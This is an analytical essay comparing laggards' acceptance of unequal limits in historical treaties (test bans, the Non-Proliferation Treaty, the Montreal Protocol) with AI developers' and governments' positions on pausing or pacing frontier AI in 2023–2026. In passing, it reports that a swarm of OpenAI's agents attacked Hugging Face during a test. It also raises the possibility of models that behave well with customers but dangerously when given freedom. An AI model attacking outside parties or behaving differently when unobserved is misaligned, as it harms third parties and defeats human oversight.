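The partial test ban of 1963 required little sacrifice from its three original members, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had been testing for years and could continue underground. France had tested its first bomb only in 1960, China was still a year away from its first test, and neither signed. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud that would protect the existing nuclear monopoly, and President de Gaulle said it would not stop France from arming itself. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

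France and China accepted a complete ban only after finishing their nuclear tests. France carried out its last one in January 1996 and China in July, and both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September, on the day it opened for signature. China still hadn't caught up in experience, having carried out only 45 tests, compared with about 200 by France and more than 1,000 by the United States. It had probably learned enough to trust its warheads, and another hundred tests might not have made it much safer.

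Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. A laggard that has reached this point can stop building weapons without matching the leader. They see no obvious point at which the value of AI levels off, so a laggard in AI might never feel it had enough. China's signature is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neither China nor the United States ratified the treaty.

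### Second rank for most countries

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and every other member promised not to acquire any. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology to countries that lacked it. According to Stafford and Trager, other governments then objected to a permanent division between themselves and the nuclear powers. The objectors included several countries that US intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967. Under the final terms, inspections must not hamper a member's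 economic development, and all members agree to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy as fully as possible. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Non-nuclear members kept some protection in case these promises failed. They could withdraw with three months' notice, and the treaty would last only 25 years unless members extended it. In 1995, the members extended it indefinitely, even though all five nuclear powers still had their weapons. As part of that bargain, the nuclear powers committed to finishing a complete test ban by 1996.

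Scholars disagree about how much the civilian technology mattered. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, a historian who argues that the United States wasn't committed to helping countries that joined, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some that stayed out. They reply that the promise was essential to winning consent in 1968. Swango's own account supports part of this, since American allies and non-aligned countries both said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. Stafford and Trager also see the treaty as an example of their Goldilocks effect, because some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough away to prefer assistance.

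Other explanations fit just as well. Many of the countries most able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection, so American strength reassured them, whereas in a race the leader's strength threatens the others. The treaty also kept a country's neighbours from getting the bomb. A government could accept staying behind the United States permanently if this made it less likely to fall behind a neighbour.

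China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized it as a nuclear power. India sought a security guarantee from the existing nuclear powers, didn't get one that satisfied it, and refused to sign the treaty. In 1974, it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This example strongly supports leaders who worry about sharing technology. India also rejected the 1996 test ban, partly because the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable for disarmament, and tested again in 1998. In 2008, the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it still hadn't signed the treaty.

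Promises to countries that do give up weapons can also fail. Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union and transferred them to Russia in the 1990s, in return for compensation and for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine never had full operational control of the weapons, so how much bargaining power it gave up is uncertain, but by 2014 it had no quick way to regain any.

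### A later deadline and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most important were CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries made and used most of them, so an immediate freeze at existing levels would have left poor countries with far smaller allowances than rich ones.

The protocol instead required rich countries to freeze their use and then halve it by the late 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person had ten more years and could meanwhile increase their use to that level. A country using 0.1 kg per person could therefore triple its use while richer ones cut theirs.

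China and India still held back because they would have to pay for substitutes that Western companies had developed. In 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. By then members had also agreed to eliminate CFCs entirely. Rich countries largely stopped producing them by 1996, and the deadline for developing countries was 2010.

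Developing countries were unlikely to refuse to stop making CFCs in 2010, because substitutes were widely available by then, the fund had helped to pay for them, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Continuing to make CFCs also could not give any country power over another. The case shows that money and time can win over a laggard whose main objection is cost, but it is poor evidence about a laggard that fears what the leader will do with its lead.

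### Which cases count against the claim

| Agreement | Form of deal | Guarantee to the trailing side | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Equal ceiling of zero, with the leader disarming last | Shared know-how and plants spread among countries, once control was working | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Fixed ratio, with Japan at 60% | No new fortifications in much of the Pacific | Almost 15 years, until the end of 1936 |
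| Partial test ban, 1963 | Ban on all tests except underground | None for countries that had just started testing | Lasting for its members, but France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two ranks, permanent since 1995 | Civilian technology, disarmament talks and a right to withdraw | In force since 1970, without India |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Equal ceiling of zero tests | None, but France and China had finished testing | Lacked the ratifications needed to take effect |
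| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Common limits with a later deadline for developing countries | Ten extra years, and a fund from 1990 | In force since 1989 |

Laggards sometimes accept inferiority, as Japan did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the non-nuclear members did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan is the more useful example for a race between rivals, because it accepted a lower limit than the country it thought it was most likely to fight. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty weren't racing the superpowers. The Montreal Protocol isn't evidence either way, since it didn't require developing countries to stay behind.

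A narrower claim would be that laggards refuse when they expect to catch up without too great a sacrifice. The Soviet Union in 1946, China in 1963 and India in 1968 all refused and went on to build a bomb, while Japan, which accepted its treaty in 1922, had little hope of matching American shipbuilding. But Japan still had little hope of that in 1934, when it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its politics had changed much more than its industrial position, so even a laggard that gains from an unequal treaty may come to find it humiliating.

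We can't tell from these cases how often laggards refuse. Suppose leaders propose 20 unequal deals, and laggards sign five and turn down the rest so early that few people remember them. A historian who studied only treaties would find that every laggard accepted. Including famous failures doesn't correct this bias, because people remember them for other reasons. The Baruch Plan is well known partly because the Cold War followed, and the Washington treaty partly because Japan and the United States later went to war.

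Leaders also tend not to make offers that they expect the other side to reject, or that would require them to give up too much. The American draft of September 1967, which would have matched the Soviet number of land-based launchers, appears in neither a list of treaties nor a list of refusals because nobody sent it. A fairer sample would include every serious proposal that a leader considered, sent or not, along with its outcome. Even that sample would be small, and its cases would not be independent. The roughly 190 countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty joined on the same terms and under pressure from the same two superpowers, so they provide much less evidence than 190 separate bargains would.

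## What leading and trailing AI developers have said and signed, 2023–2026

AI companies tend to announce what they refuse to sign as well as what they sign, so forgotten offers distort their record less than the history of treaties. Each position can also be compared with the developer's rank at the time. For 2023 to 2025, a convenient ranking is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It measures what users like, which is only a rough guide to capability. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic's best model trailed OpenAI's and Google's on the leaderboard but beat them on several coding tests.

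OpenAI led in 2023. By August 2024 it was swapping first place with Google, with xAI, Anthropic and Meta close behind. In July 2025 Google was first and OpenAI second. When Google's Gemini passed OpenAI on industry benchmarks later that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză?*

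The evidence about who led in September 2026 is rougher. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, and Alberto thought it would be hard for anyone else to catch Anthropic and OpenAI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Two months later, Google said its newest model ranked first on a public index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. If so, no developer has recently had a secure lead, and the record shows only how developers behave when their lead is narrow.

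### A pause letter from behind

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed this on a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail and didn't explain where a pause was needed (Inc. Russia).

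Musk had registered a new AI company that same month. He announced it as xAI in July, and it released its first model in November. In March he had no model, so he was far behind when he supported the limit. But the letter proposed capping every developer at the level of GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to wait while a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up. Musk's signature therefore doesn't show that he would have accepted a limit that kept him behind.

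In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for thinking the 2023 pause made little sense. He argued that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody had a good use for the extra time.

### OpenAI's licence and its promise to step aside

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a set level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety rules. A few days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international body to inspect AI systems, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability grew each year. They wanted to exempt less capable models, which would have exempted small companies but not a rival whose models were nearly as capable as OpenAI's.

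In private, OpenAI was less keen on limits. Documents that Time published in June showed it had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

OpenAI had made a much more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. OpenAI was in effect promising to accept second place, which laggards supposedly refuse to do. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it promised to act as though its enmity towards a careful rival were zero.

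Anthropic looks like the kind of rival the charter describes. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with a declared focus on safety, and by Karpf's account it was ahead in September 2026. OpenAI has kept competing anyway. It can argue that the condition has not been met, since OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies and people disagree about what counts as AGI.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a competitive ecosystem instead of a race with a single winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should promise the same. Under this pledge, OpenAI would stop if it couldn't finish safely, while the charter's condition for stopping is that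 another developer could.

### Two laws and a code

In late 2023, EU negotiators were planning binding rules for foundation models, the large models that other products build on. The French, German and Italian governments wanted codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French start-up founded that April, lobbied against the binding rules, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already joined executives of more than 150 companies in warning that the draft AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness.

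Both companies were well behind OpenAI, so their opposition fits the claim about laggards. But both published their models for anyone to download. A developer that does this can't monitor or recall a model afterwards, and rules on models threaten its business whether it leads or trails.

California's SB 1047 produced almost the opposite pattern in 2024. The bill would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google, the two companies at the top of the leaderboard, opposed it, as did Meta. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk called it a tough call but supported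 it. More than 100 current and former employees of these companies backed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September.

The EU's code of practice followed in July 2025. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act.

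Mistral's signature is weak evidence against the claim about laggards. The Act was going to apply to Mistral anyway, and a week before the code appeared, Mensch had joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main obligations by two years.

### The leaders ask for limits

In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Fortune, the report supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. Olson and Schechner, of the Wall Street Journal, quoted its warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". This position falls between the two thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a competitor joins a shared pause but won't pause alone.

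The employees' letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which made the letter much easier to sign.

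Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, while xAI was missing. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. People at the leading companies were thus more likely to sign, but Anthropic's long history of attracting employees who worry about AI probably explains more of the difference than its rank does.

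On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
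- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he repeated the condition that the United States keep its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, terms that Chinese officials and state media had already attacked. His plan would set shared limits for companies but preserve the gap between countries.

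The November essay also contained five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes them as compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with capability. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that fell short. During the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its successor.

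Such a rule could shrink a lead. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, relies entirely on its newest model for research, and has to wait 75 days. If B doesn't have to wait because its models don't advance the frontier, A's lead shrinks to about two weeks. A real leader would lose less, since its researchers could keep using older models.

OpenAI's proposal was closer to a single limit for all developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman added in an essay that the limits could rise as safety improved.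 According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference from Anthropic's plan is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among the labs rather than to the law.

### Support and resistance from behind

Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", although Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto. But neither Altman nor Musk backed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

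Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his argument that each lab should slow down by itself when safety requires it, as Meta had done by delaying its Muse model. He thought companies already had good reasons to be careful, because users don't want agents that disobey them and courts can make a company pay for harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*

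Zuckerberg was denying that safety comes at the expense of performance. If he is right, competition makes AI safer and developers have little need for an agreement. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well with customers and dangerously when it has more freedom. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

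The one limit he favoured was that labs should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. That would suit Meta well, since it has billions of users, and a laggard's proposed limit can be as self-interested as a leader's.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting controls on chip exports to China, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Huang's opposition is weak evidence about leaders or laggards, because Nvidia sells chips to both, and limits on computing power or exports threaten its sales whichever developer is ahead.

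Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as self-regulation that nobody can legally enforce. Sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had made similar voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments were so easy to make that leaders and laggards both signed them, so the signatures don't help to tell the two groups apart.

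Meta may offer a better test, because it seems to have caught up. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, described its models in October as having reached the frontier and killed any hope of pacing it. On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more worried. He doubted that people could control unlimited recursive self-improvement and called for the whole industry to act in "meaningfully different" ways, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*

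Wang's essay may not show that Meta, a laggard, became more open to limits as it caught up, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1960s. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that the essay didn't specify any changes. The next day Wang defended Meta's record and repeated Zuckerberg's September proposal on computing power. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he was also reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. That result could have alarmed him wherever Meta ranked.

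### Counting the cases

The table sorts the main positions by whether the developer was one of the top two at the time (leading) or not (trailing). It leaves out the voluntary promises that nearly everyone signed and counts the pacing debate only once, in September 2026, because the July and November statements mostly came from the same companies.

| Proposal | Leaders in favour | Leaders against | Trailing, in favour | Trailing, against |
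|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | OpenAI | Musk | None |
| Licensing, May 2023 | OpenAI | None | None | None |
| Strict EU rules on models, 2023 | None | OpenAI | None | Meta, Mistral |
| SB 1047, 2024 | None | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic, xAI | Meta |
| EU code, 2025 | Google, OpenAI | None | Anthropic, Mistral, xAI | Meta |
| Pacing, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | Google, xAI | Meta |

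Ten of these 22 positions fit the idea that leaders favour limits and laggards oppose them. Leaders supported limits in five of nine cases and trailing developers in eight of 13, which is almost the same share. Meta accounts for four of the five cases in which a trailing developer opposed a limit. The other was Mistral, which later signed the EU code.

The result depends somewhat on who counts as a leader. If Anthropic counts as one in 2024 and 2025 because of its coding results, leaders support limits in seven of 11 cases and the rest do in six of 11. Of the 22 positions, 12 then fit the pattern of leaders supporting limits and the rest not, and 10 don't. The difference is still too small to mean much in a sample where the same few companies appear repeatedly.

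Date explains these positions better than rank does. The leaders favoured a limit in one of their five positions in 2023 and 2024, and in all four in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI was among the leaders in every row, so its rank can't explain why it opposed SB 1047 and later called for common limits. The proposals also changed. The EU code, for example, was a milder test than SB 1047 because it was voluntary. But by September 2026 Altman was supporting the kind of slowdown he had criticised in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face had clearly shaken him, and he compared it to science fiction, according to Inc. Russia.

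This evidence counts mainly against the belief that companies in front generally want regulation and those behind generally don't. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that laggards refuse limits that would keep them in second place, because hardly anyone has offered a trailing company such a limit. The pause letter would have let laggards catch up, and the laws and the code applied the same rules to every developer above a threshold, so trailing companies had no strong reason to fear that any of them would keep them behind permanently.

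### Concern or self-protection

The leaders' support in 2026 could come from fear of the technology or from a wish to protect their position. Karpf partly accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the winning company choose the pace. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report came only days after the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. According to Inc. Russia, Altman conceded that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

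The two motives can also coexist. Amodei believes that a company can improve its rivals' safety practices more easily when it is ahead of them, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this would defend a lead out of concern about risk.

Conduct can still help to distinguish real concern from self-protection. A developer that is mainly protecting its position should lose interest in limits when it falls behind. Anthropic gave SB 1047 guarded support when it was behind on the leaderboard, and it still wanted a law in 2026 when it was ahead. This is some evidence of real concern, but a reputation for safety is useful at any rank. Amodei says that candidates join Anthropic because of its responsible practices and that other companies then feel pressure to copy those practices.

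The details of a proposal can also indicate a company's motives. A company that only wanted protection might ask for one lenient federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes both. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable even if they follow those rules. His principles also cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt at first. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, still thinks that rules only a company with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents "close the club". His criticism applies most strongly to start-ups that later try to reach the frontier.

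Another of Anthropic's requests would help the leader more directly. According to Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Anthropic says it is concerned about misuse and denies ever having wanted a ban on freely downloadable models. But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a laggard to catch up, so the request would make sense whether the motive was to prevent misuse or to protect the leader's position.

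OpenAI's plan would be more convincing if Pachocki had named an initial limit. He admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its own code, according to Diario TI. If OpenAI accepted a limit that an independent body set below the level of its next model, its rivals could see that it was giving something up. A limit that OpenAI expected to reach long after everyone else wouldn't constrain it for years, and one just above its current level would soon stop it but let laggards catch up.

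Developers' spending and lobbying are stronger evidence of their positions than their essays. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November essay, was an early funder of the political fund Leading the Future. In 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described that fund and Meta's own funds as expected to push for industry-friendly regulation. If Brockman and OpenAI are now serious about limits, Leading the Future should stop opposing candidates who support them. It would also help to know what each company tells legislators in private, since OpenAI's public and private positions differed in 2023.

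Accepting a setback while rivals carry on is even stronger evidence, and both leaders delayed or paused training in the autumn of 2026. But a company may also slow down to fix a security problem that would have hurt its business. The motives would be easier to tell apart if a leader fell behind after slowing down and still kept to its limits, or if Google or Meta took a clear lead and began asking for limits it had previously resisted.

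## What the United States, China and others have said and signed, 2023–2026

Trailing companies have rarely had to consider a limit that would keep them in second place. China has come closer to facing such a limit, because Amodei's plan of September 2026 would have preserved the American lead. How much China would have given up depends on the size of that lead, and published measures of it differ widely.

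### How far behind China is

The top American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimates the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

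The 2.7% and the four months could describe the same gap. If the best model scores 100 on a test and the best score rises by 8 points a year, a rival 2.7 points behind is four months behind. If it rises by 4 points a year, the same rival is eight months behind.

The size of a percentage gap also depends on where the rating scale starts. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index based its comparison on Chatbot Arena ratings. If the 2026 figure has the same basis and the best American model is rated about 1,500, the best Chinese model is about 40 points lower, and people would prefer the American one in about 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that 56% unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

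Epoch's figure covers open models in general, though many of the strongest are Chinese. It also can't include models that American companies keep to themselves. The institute's range may be wider because models that users like equally can differ a lot on long technical tasks.

Chips are a measure of how fast a country can advance in future. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if it rents foreign chips, uses its own more efficiently or learns from the leader. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. China's Commerce Ministry denies the accusation but calls the practice common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

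This dispute affects how secure the American lead is. If China depends on American discoveries as heavily as the follower in Gan's example depends on the leader's, and lags by four to seven months, the United States could halt its programme for roughly eight to 14 months before China overtook it. If China depends on them less, it would overtake sooner.

China may already be ahead on price and use. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models aren't equally capable, but a Chinese company can evidently win customers without matching the most advanced models.

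Each side can choose the measure that suits its argument. President Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and Qi cites the 2.7% figure to argue that Americans who want to slow down are afraid of losing their lead.

### A leader that refuses to slow down

American officials rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Trump dismissed the idea on 14 September 2026, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The next day, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create, but he also thought it was important to stay ahead. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American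 leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

By November, Trump was less firm. He told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulation as long as it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). On 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The American lead had not obviously changed in those two months, but Trump was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

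Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, takes a different position from his government's. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

Some models suggest that a government will show more restraint if it thinks it is far ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, a leader that is far enough ahead always joins a shared pause. But Mike Johnson's objection was based on the assumption that China would carry on, and in that case the model's leader pauses only if it thinks losing control of AI is a serious enough danger.

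Trump doesn't seem to think AI is very dangerous. In Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. He also sees a lot to lose by coming second. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters, using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. In the models' terms, this suggests high enmity, which can make even a leader take large risks.

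Bessent describes the American labs' lead as the country's shield against hostile foreign AI, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). Most of the models leave out this reason for keeping a lead. In those with a safety–performance tradeoff, a leader becomes safer by giving up part of its lead. For Bessent, that would be dangerous because the lead itself provides the safety.

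This is plausible for cyber defence, where a defender with the better model may find weaknesses before an attacker does, but much less plausible for accidents in the leading labs. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, contrary to Bessent's claim that any attack using AI comes from Chinese models.

None of these reasons fully explains why the United States has not proposed a freeze that would keep it ahead, as President Lyndon Johnson did in 1964. One likely obstacle is that somebody would have to check that countries complied. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A government would also see a freeze as a loss if it expected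 its companies to pull further ahead or counted on the money they will make.

### What Beijing rejects and what it asks for

Washington doesn't appear to have made China an offer to slow down. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was responding to American companies when he said on 14 September that countries should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper good governance. In the remarks that Qi reports, Guo did not complain about China being held in second place or reject limits in general.

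Commentators made that complaint more openly. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that those who find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would slow down itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or paused training that autumn. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of danger an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. A column in Global Times described Amodei's plan as part of a Cold War playbook. The government presumably didn't object to these views appearing in a state newspaper, but they don't commit it to refusing anything.

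Officials come closest to the same argument when they discuss access to technology. China's minister of state security wrote in September that some countries use their built-up advantages in AI and the language of national security to restrict other countries' access, according to The Insider. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry had already told the United States in April to end its "technological coercion". On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

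After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This resembles the Soviet demand in 1968 that arms limits give neither side a military advantage, though Wang was describing the whole relationship and the Soviet government was answering a proposal for arms talks.

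Amodei wanted both slower progress and tighter chip controls, so China's hostile reaction doesn't show which it objected to more. The article in The Brussels Times argues that China would have refused a slowdown even without the chip controls. China seems to be closing the gap in models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages began to show. This is a good reason to refuse a freeze, but an equal ceiling would still let China draw level, so it is a reason to refuse one only if China expects to overtake the United States.

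At the White House, Xi said the United States and China should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Access to American technology would help China catch up, but Xi offered no restraint in return. In the deal Stafford and Trager model, the laggard must stop its own research to get the leader's older discoveries.

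China offers poorer countries the kind of access it wants from the United States. At a meeting it held with Zambia in New York in September 2024, it announced an action plan for building up other countries' AI capacity, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024). In June 2026, the ministry said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that concentrates on open models and the global South, was founded later that month.

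Open models are in one respect a stronger guarantee than an online service, because a country that has downloaded a model keeps it even if relations with China deteriorate. But China has its own reasons for offering them, since they spread its products. The Brussels Times calls China's talk of responsible governance a business opportunity, especially if American companies slow down.

### Agreements from Bletchley to Shenzhen

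At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks, but the declaration doesn't limit what anyone may build.

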